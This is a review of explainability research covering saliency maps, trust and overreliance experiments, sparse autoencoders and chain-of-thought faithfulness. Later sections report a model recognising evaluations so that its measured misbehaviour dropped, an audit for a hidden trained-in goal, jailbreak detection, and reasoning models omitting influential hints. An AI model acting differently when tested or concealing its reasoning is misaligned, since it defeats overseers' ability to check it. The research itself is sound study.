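On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with saliency maps, even for images from unrelated classes that did not contain the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person. The results don't contradict the blinded study, because an explanation can contain information that its recipient can't use.

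The signals were also "unknown" only in a limited sense. The classifier learned from 140 models, each labelled by whether it relied on the signal in question. An engineer who could produce those models would already know what to look for. A more useful test would train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it recognises one that relies on noise. If it did, engineers could use it to screen a new model for faults nobody had thought of. The test should also use more realistic images than simple shapes.

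### Shortcuts in real models

Researchers have found spurious signals, or shortcuts, that nobody planted. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to examine systems that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The systems seemed accurate but failed in new hospitals because they relied on features unrelated to the disease. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists lateral markers, annotations and image borders among these shortcuts.

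DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect shortcuts in general, since they describe the way researchers had collected the training images as almost ideal for learning them. If the images of infected patients come from different hospitals than the others, for example, any mark peculiar to one hospital helps to predict the diagnosis. Someone who knows that the diagnosis should depend on the lungs can recognise a highlighted letter in the corner as a problem without having suspected that particular mark beforehand.

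Saliency maps can therefore support discovery when the recipient knows where the evidence should be and the shortcut is visible somewhere else in the image. This was true for the driver-monitoring engineers interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that their raised-cheek detector was responding to the mouth. Knowing where the evidence should be would not help with a blur, or with a shortcut inside the lungs. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, DeGrave and colleagues used both explanation methods and generative adversarial networks, which can produce synthetic images.

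A map alone leaves more doubt about whether a model uses a shortcut. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations as well as the lungs, and describes the features outside the lungs as "possibly" shortcuts. This caution is appropriate because Adebayo and colleagues' maps highlighted tags that the model ignored.

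A famous case from 2019 seems closer to true discovery. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw that an attribution map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, and then found that the watermark appeared in only one class. *Feature salience* (2026) accepts both observations but disputes the common inference that such maps systematically reveal what a model has learned. It argues that attributions depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task. If so, the map may have highlighted the watermark just because it was conspicuous.

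The map still led the researchers to something they could check, but one case can't show how often this happens. Someone who inspects hundreds of maps and finds nothing has little to publish and doesn't know whether the model was sound or the maps missed a fault.

### Newer tests and methods

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have continued to plant signals, often in other kinds of data. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The paper claims that they would also expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it. This doesn't follow, because the developer would have to pick a recording with a cough and recognise the cough as irrelevant. The explanation for a model trained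 on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance, so a false alarm is possible here too.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) comes closer to testing discovery. It studies classifiers that combine images and text, using a method that flags a prediction if the balance between the two departs from the model's usual pattern. On medical data, planting a hospital marker in the images changed the dominant source from text to image. At the stricter of two thresholds, the method flagged every image shortcut tested and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. The engineer doesn't need to know what the shortcut is, but she needs a set of normal cases to define the usual pattern. If most of the hospital's images carry the marker, relying on it is part of that pattern, and the method may not flag it. Each test group had only 10 to 15 candidate inputs.

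Other methods make it easier to search many images for a pattern. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses the difficulty the driver-monitoring engineers had with averaging maps. It summarises saliency by image segment instead of by pixel, and reports finding shortcuts that barely affected accuracy. But the segments must correspond to the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues tried a related method that divides images into segments and treats them as concepts. It isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

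*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) criticises most analyses of saliency maps for examining one image at a time and assuming that people can see the shortcut. It proposes an automated audit that calculates correlations between attributions to find regions linked to a sensitive attribute. The auditor must specify the attribute, but not the visual cue the model uses to detect it.

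For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) tests candidate cues against the training data. For example, to find out whether a model has learned that exclamation marks indicate a positive review, the method checks whether the model labels negative reviews as positive more often when they contain exclamation marks. If a cue passes this statistical test, a second stage uses altered texts to check whether it causes the prediction. This is much closer to querying the model directly than to reading an attribution. However, the method cannot test the most dangerous cues, those that always match the label in the training data, because they leave no counterexamples.

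An interpretable model can make spurious signals easier to discover by listing what it uses. A concept bottleneck model, for example, bases its prediction on a set of concepts that people can inspect. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students reviewed such concepts in six sessions and marked the spurious ones, so that the developers could remove them and retrain the model. Recognising a hospital tag on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted. But the students knew they were looking for spurious concepts, and a signal such as a blur may never appear on the list under a recognisable name.

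Adebayo and colleagues compared models that relied almost completely on a signal with models that ignored it, but a real model may rely on a shortcut only slightly. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests the cases in between. It adds a coloured block to a share of each class's training images, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and trains a classifier at each level. It then measures whether attributions to real concepts change as the classifiers rely more on the block. A strong correlation would show that the attributions track reliance across the 11 classifiers. An engineer with only one model would still need to know what level of attribution to expect from a model that doesn't rely on a shortcut.

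## Experiments on explanations used to build trust

Doctors, loan officers and other expert users also need to notice when a model is wrong, but they see one case at a time and are usually thinking about the patient or applicant, not the model. Organisations often say that explanations for these users should build trust, which was one of the two most common goals in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey. Building trust can mean getting people to accept a model and follow its advice more often, or encouraging appropriate reliance, which includes rejecting wrong advice. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists winning acceptance and revealing faulty reasoning as separate purposes, and warns that poor explanations can cause both too much trust and too little.

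### Acceptance and appropriate reliance

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications using a model that recommends approving or refusing each one. The recommendation is right for 80 applications and wrong for 20. The table shows invented figures for her decisions with and without an explanation.

| Advice | Accepted, no explanation | Rejected, no explanation | Accepted, with explanation | Rejected, with explanation |
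|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80) | 60 | 20 | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong (20) | 5 | 15 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 84 | 16 |

With the explanation, the officer follows the model 84 times instead of 65, but makes 72 correct decisions (68 + 4) instead of 75 (60 + 15). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses "overreliance" to mean accepting wrong advice and "underreliance" to mean rejecting right advice. The officer's underreliance falls from 20 cases to 12, while her overreliance rises from 5 to 16. If the lender only measured how often she followed the model, it would consider the explanation a success.

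Total accuracy can also be misleading. If a more persuasive explanation led the officer to accept all the advice, she would make 80 correct decisions without using any judgement.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations improved people's accuracy, but the AI would have done better alone. In one, people who tried to identify deceptive reviews were right 51% of the time unaided and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a study, an explanation could improve results just by making people follow the AI's advice more often.

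### Explanations and confidence scores

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, and after screening had about 100 for each version of each task. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. In pilot studies, unaided people got 85–87% of the reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right.

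Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. For LSAT questions, it was a short written argument for the recommended answer.

On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when an explanation was added. No type of explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks.

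The totals combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on the AI less.

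The confidence score was hard to improve on because it already showed where most of the mistakes were. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident.

LIME's highlights show which words made the classifier lean towards "positive", and there are such words whether or not the review is positive. A reader can use them to detect a mistake only by noticing that the classifier has missed something, such as a negative ending. Bansal and colleagues analysed about 400 participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI, and only 17 mentioned using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning.

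Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made participants less likely to agree with uncertain advice, but those who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer, and accuracy did not significantly improve.

The LSAT results are weak evidence about post hoc explanations because one of the researchers, not the model, wrote the arguments. The researcher argued for every option, including the wrong ones, so it is unsurprising that participants sometimes found a wrong answer convincing. The beer review results are more relevant, though Bansal and colleagues caution that these findings may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions.

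### Models that people can read

An interpretable model avoids the risk of an unfaithful explanation, but people may still not know when to follow it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave almost identical predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

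In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, despite reporting slightly more confidence in them (by 0.25 on a five-point scale). Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

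The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the unusual layout, so its estimate was much too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected the estimate less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices reduced to a tenth, gave the same result.

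The formula showed participants the evidence they needed, which was that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were overwhelmed by the detail and overlooked the strange layout. Their later experiments support this. When participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model, those with the formula corrected its mistakes better than those with the formula had in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between people with and without the formula almost disappeared.

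These results suggest that a user who needs to catch mistakes may benefit more from a warning about unusual cases than from seeing how the model works. But the evidence comes from very few apartments. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far participants moved from the model's estimate.

### Clinicians and biased models

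Doctors might notice problems that online participants would miss. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

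Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, and their average baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw a standard model's predictions for three patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for three others. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, received explanations with the predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

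| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its explanations were heatmaps on the X-rays that highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

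This should have been a favourable case for a saliency map. The clinicians knew that evidence of pneumonia should be in the lungs, and the map clearly highlighted something else. But a clinician can't tell from a highlighted bone alone that the model is estimating the patient's age. Even a clinician who realises this can't conclude that the diagnosis is wrong, because a patient over 80 may well have pneumonia. The map is evidence that the model's reasoning is bad, but the clinician still has to diagnose the patient.

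Jabbour and colleagues overstate their result slightly when they conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm from biased models. The estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations could have increased the harm or undone more than half of it. But clinicians in the study who had explanations still did much worse with a biased model than with no model. Regulators therefore can't assume that showing clinicians a heatmap will protect patients from a biased model.

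### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues respond to such results by arguing that overreliance is not inevitable. In their view, people choose between doing a task themselves, checking the AI's answer and accepting it unchecked, depending on the effort and reward. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task, which the explanations in many earlier experiments didn't do. For example, checking an AI's estimate of the calories in each ingredient of a meal takes about as much effort as estimating the total oneself.

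Five studies tested this theory with a total of 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Participants who saw explanations accepted the AI's wrong answers as often on easy mazes as those who saw only its predictions, but less often on harder mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand, and overreliance also fell when correct answers paid more.

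Researchers could use the theory to explain away almost any disappointing result by deciding only afterwards that checking had taken too much effort. The fifth study reduces this problem by measuring how much money an explanation was worth to participants. They valued explanations more when the task was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

The results are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes are an especially favourable case. Anyone can check a proposed route by seeing whether it crosses a wall, without knowing anything about the model that produced it. Attributions rarely allow such a check. A loan officer who sees that credit history contributed −8 to an applicant's score can understand the model's calculation perfectly and still not know whether the applicant will repay, and making the attribution easier to read wouldn't change this.

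An attribution can still help her when the mistake is in an input she can verify, as with the borrower whose file understated her credit history. It would not help if the file were correct and the model gave too much weight to old defaults, unless she already knew how much weight they deserved.

Looking for a visible abnormality is more like solving a maze. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays and decided whether each showed at least one lung lesion. Those with an explainable AI had an average balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared to 79.1% for those whose AI gave no explanation, an estimated improvement of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

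Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rate on images with lesions and the success rate on images without them. Both groups detected 90.4% of disease cases. If that figure is the success rate on images with lesions, the rate on images without lesions must have risen from about 68% to 77%, and the benefit would have come entirely from fewer false alarms.

This result fits the theory if the explanation shows the radiologist where the supposed lesion is, because she can look there and decide whether it is real. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had a harder task because they had to combine the X-ray with other evidence to find the cause of an illness. However, the averages include both right and wrong advice, so the radiologists may have improved partly by following a good model more often.

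Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures led people to accept less of the wrong advice but also less of the right advice.

### Testing the wrong thing

Researchers often test explanations by asking people to say which they prefer or to predict the model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether these tests show how well people make decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

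The AI explained its answers either by showing four meals it had classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, a proxy for the real task. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendations and its explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
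|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Performance did not differ between the two explanations on the proxy task, but it differed by 15 percentage points on the real task when the AI was wrong. People also preferred one explanation on the proxy task and the other on the real task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people who only have to judge a meal can ignore it. Experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also show that being able to predict a model's output does not guarantee using the model well.

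Asking people about the real task would have been no better, because they preferred and trusted the explanation that left them worse at catching mistakes. This evidence comes from one fairly small experiment in which each person saw only about three wrong answers with each explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

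A company that wants people to accept its AI should choose the ingredient list, while one that wants people to catch the AI's mistakes should choose the similar meals. A company that has decided only that it wants to "build trust" may ask users which explanation they trust more and end up choosing the ingredient list, which is worse for catching mistakes. The experiment shows how an unclear purpose could lead to a poor choice, but not how often companies choose this way.

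Explanations improved overall accuracy, from 68% for people who saw only recommendations to 74%. This is weaker evidence of appropriate reliance than it seems, because participants, who were right only 46% of the time unaided, could have scored 75% by always following the AI. The group without explanations also had only 19 members.

### Fraud analysts

Application-grounded evaluation, which tests an explanation with its real users on their real task, avoids some of these problems. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used this approach with fraud analysts, who reviewed real financial transactions with the help of a model already in use. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method.

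The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate. Each type of explanation recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

Whether the explanations helped therefore depends on what they are compared with. A company that already shows its analysts the model's score has reason to add an explanation, but on this evidence, one that only wants accurate decisions would do better to show neither. A company with too many transactions for analysts to examine each one slowly may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for faster decisions, but it has to decide how much before it can say which explanation is best.

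The researchers added information in stages, so practice or tiredness may have affected the later decisions as well as the added information. They also used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions. Real fraud is much rarer, so a method that helps analysts recognise legitimate purchases could be more valuable in practice than it appears in the test. An accuracy rate also counts a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked purchase as equally bad, although they may cost the company very different amounts.

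Explanations could improve analysts' decisions even if knowing the model's reasons doesn't help, because any list of features might make analysts look at the transaction again. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. It tests the same three attribution methods and an ad hoc method that the researchers expected to be worse. If analysts do equally well with the ad hoc explanations, the specific scores from SHAP or LIME are not what helps them. The experiment involved only three professional analysts, so its results could depend heavily on how those three work.

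### Understanding and trust in newer work

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied an assistant that explains a model's advice in conversation and found that higher trust did not necessarily lead to appropriate reliance. The explanations made people trust the system more, feel they understood it better and find it more useful, which may partly explain why they relied on it too much.

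People who did better on an objective test of how the model used its features made better decisions and were more willing to follow correct advice. This suggests that testing people's understanding is more useful than asking whether they feel they understand. But these people were also more willing to follow some wrong advice. The result is also a correlation. People who are good at the task may simply find the model easier to understand, so teaching others how it works may not improve their decisions.

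Martens and colleagues call for research into how often poor explanations lead to wrong decisions and how serious the consequences are. Laboratory experiments can't provide those figures, because researchers choose how often the AI is wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, while Jabbour and colleagues used a biased model for half of the patients that clinicians diagnosed with AI help. If a model is rarely wrong, an explanation that increases overreliance may still improve most decisions but make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

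## Language models: explanation tools tested on stated tasks

The clinicians and fraud analysts in these experiments received a score or a label, sometimes with an explanation. A large language model writes text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers have tried to explain it in two other ways. One uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The other uses the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer.

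### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, x. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts x into a longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give a common version:

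z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make x̂ as close as possible to x. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. A large collection of text involves very many concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few. Researchers therefore hope that a sparse z will have one entry for each concept. These entries are also called latents to avoid confusion with input features such as income.

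Researchers usually name a latent by showing another language model some texts that activate the latent strongly and some that don't, then asking what the activating texts have in common. Latents named this way include ones for the Byzantine Empire and for numbers between 10 and 20. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response.

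Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to make any internal state of a model readable. The team judged its progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed these states at a given level of sparsity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) regret this choice, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the result to be useful. A low error can also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features, in which autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

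### Steering and detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with other methods on two tasks: steering a model's output towards a concept, and detecting whether a text contains that concept. It used two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing autoencoders for these models.

Steering with an autoencoder meant adding a multiple of one latent's direction to the model's internal activity while it was writing. Another language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the user's question therefore scores zero.

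The simplest alternative was prompting, which asks the model to include the concept. Difference in means takes the average internal activity on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity on labelled examples. LoRA is a form of further training that takes relatively little compute. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns to detect and steer at the same time. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

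| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Poor labels for the latents seem to explain much of the autoencoders' weakness at detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored those labels and picked the latent that worked best on labelled examples, the autoencoders' score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words worked about as well, and picking a better latent for detection did not improve steering. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, so a method's success at one task is no reason to choose it for the other.

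Prompting doesn't explain anything, but someone who only wants a model to mention a bridge doesn't need an explanation. Wu and colleagues were interested in alternatives to prompting and further training partly because users can get around both with jailbreaks, inputs designed to defeat a model's restrictions. The benchmark doesn't test resistance to jailbreaks, so it can't show which method would best resist them.

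Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders. They used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, which brought autoencoders close to the benchmark's LoRA result. This is a large improvement, though LoRA itself scored well below prompting. The supervised procedure also gives up one of the main advantages of autoencoders, that they learn without labelled examples.

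### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind chose a task that they expected to suit autoencoders. The task was to detect users' harmful requests, including those that used kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. They expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder latents to handle new jailbreaks well, because it would have fewer chances to learn spurious signals.

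The researchers trained classifiers on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2. Some were harmful requests with a jailbreak added. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The hardest test used other datasets, new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

A linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on the hardest test, measured on the same scale as in AxBench. No single latent could separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even in the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could, and it also worked on new requests of the same kinds, but did clearly worse on the hardest test.

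The autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activity x̂ instead of the original activity x, the probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on the hardest test. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the performance gap between its latents and linear probes.

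The team decided to give research on improving autoencoders lower priority but keep them as a tool. Nanda later explained that the team also based the decision on other failed applications and known defects in the method.

Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's tests of autoencoders, objected that the experiment tested the wrong claim. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not give a classifier with few latents an advantage on new data. His objection is a good reason not to treat the result as settling whether latents correspond to real concepts. It matters less to a company that wants to block harmful requests, because the linear probe does that better and costs little. But the probe doesn't show why it flagged a request, so a user who wants to contest the decision would need an explanation from another source.

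The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues with a different problem. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this spurious signal before comparing the classifiers, and removing it probably helped the linear probe too. But autoencoders may not be necessary for finding such faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also used them to find spurious correlations and poor-quality data, and found that simpler methods gave similar results.

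### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. Steering and detection start with a concept the user supplies, while discovery looks for one the user doesn't yet have, as when a publisher wants to know what makes people click on a headline. This resembles the difference between discovering a fault in an image classifier and confirming one.

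For the headlines, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the text, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives did, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful.

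A second example is how a language model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggests the model had chosen the rhyme in advance, and the researchers confirmed it by altering the model's internal activity.

Unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery because researchers can check a hypothesis without them. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract clicks, they can label the headlines themselves and count the clicks. But a detector that uses the same latent will miss every protest headline that fails to activate it.

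The argument is plausible, but Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after seeing which applications had worked, and Movva also led the headline study. Kantamneni and colleagues' results don't fit the distinction well, since finding an unsuspected spurious correlation is a form of discovery and the simpler methods were just as good at it. An auditor who finds no suspicious latent also has only weak evidence that the model is safe, because an autoencoder can miss 91% of the features in artificial data.

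In 2025, Anthropic tested whether researchers could discover a goal hidden in a model. According to Nanda and colleagues, some researchers trained the goal into the model, and others who did not know it tried to find it. Nanda and colleagues count extracting a hidden goal among the successes of autoencoders. However, Marks reports that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, also worked well in this exercise because the training data was easier to understand than expected. An auditor who has the training data might therefore not need an autoencoder, but an auditor who has only the model can't use semantic search on that data.

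Marks also estimates that discovery accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of methods like these, and puts more weight on removing a known problem that nobody can isolate with data. In one of his experiments, a classifier that predicted people's occupations from their biographies relied partly on gender. He and his colleagues used latents to remove this reliance without any examples that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words also worked well, and he accepts that this suggests the task was easier than he had thought. A harder version of the task would be a better test of whether autoencoders have an advantage with known concepts.

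### Choosing the task first

These disappointments led Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind to recommend that researchers choose a goal related to the safety of future AI, then find a "proxy task" that they can measure on current models. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, linear probes or reading the chain of thought, and turn to more complicated ones only if those fail. They may still follow their curiosity, but after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, they should look for a task on which they can validate what they have found.

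Testing an explanation tool on a stated task is similar to deciding what the recipient of an explanation must be able to do and then choosing a method, but it adds a measurable test. The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

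The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. This worked without a detailed understanding of the model. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to verify whether such a change comes from suppressing the recognition of tests or from a side effect of the intervention. The 8% is more useful as a warning that the original tests were unreliable than as an estimate of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

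Success at a proxy task may also fail to carry over to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Results can depend heavily on which task is chosen. Marks, for example, thinks DeepMind's own test of harmful requests gave interpretability little chance of being useful.

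Some critics reject the whole approach. One commenter on the post argues that the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to justify in advance by their applications, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin limiting themselves to plans that would work within ten years. This is a reason to fund some basic research without a stated task, but it doesn't justify a bank or a hospital using a method that nobody has tested for its intended purpose.

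*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead that researchers who keep interpretability tools but judge them by a downstream measure may achieve neither understanding nor the best result. It advises them to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". The choice seems less stark, because a task can itself require understanding. In Anthropic's exercise, auditors could succeed only by discovering something true about the model. But the objection does apply where a task requires only a change in behaviour, because steering a model successfully doesn't show that a method can explain to an auditor why the model behaved as it did.

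### Chain of thought as an explanation

Developers introduced chains of thought to improve models' answers to problems with several steps. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres, for example, first writes out the calculation of the third side, 13, and then adds the three sides to get 30. The text also looks like an explanation, and many researchers treat it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 among papers on medicine and 17 of 27 among those on autonomous systems.

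Researchers often plant a hint to test whether the text reveals what influenced an answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint must have influenced the answer, and the researchers check whether the text mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this kind of test to models trained to reason at length. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Another study they cite found 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared to 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same reasoning training. The difference between 39% and 59% for the same model suggests that the rate depends heavily on the test. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are not rates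 for current ones. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also reports systematic underreporting of hints, in a study of over 9,000 test cases.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard benchmarks, including, less often, in reasoning models. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Barez and colleagues describe another, in which a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16 but later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change, so the written steps can't be how it reached its answer.

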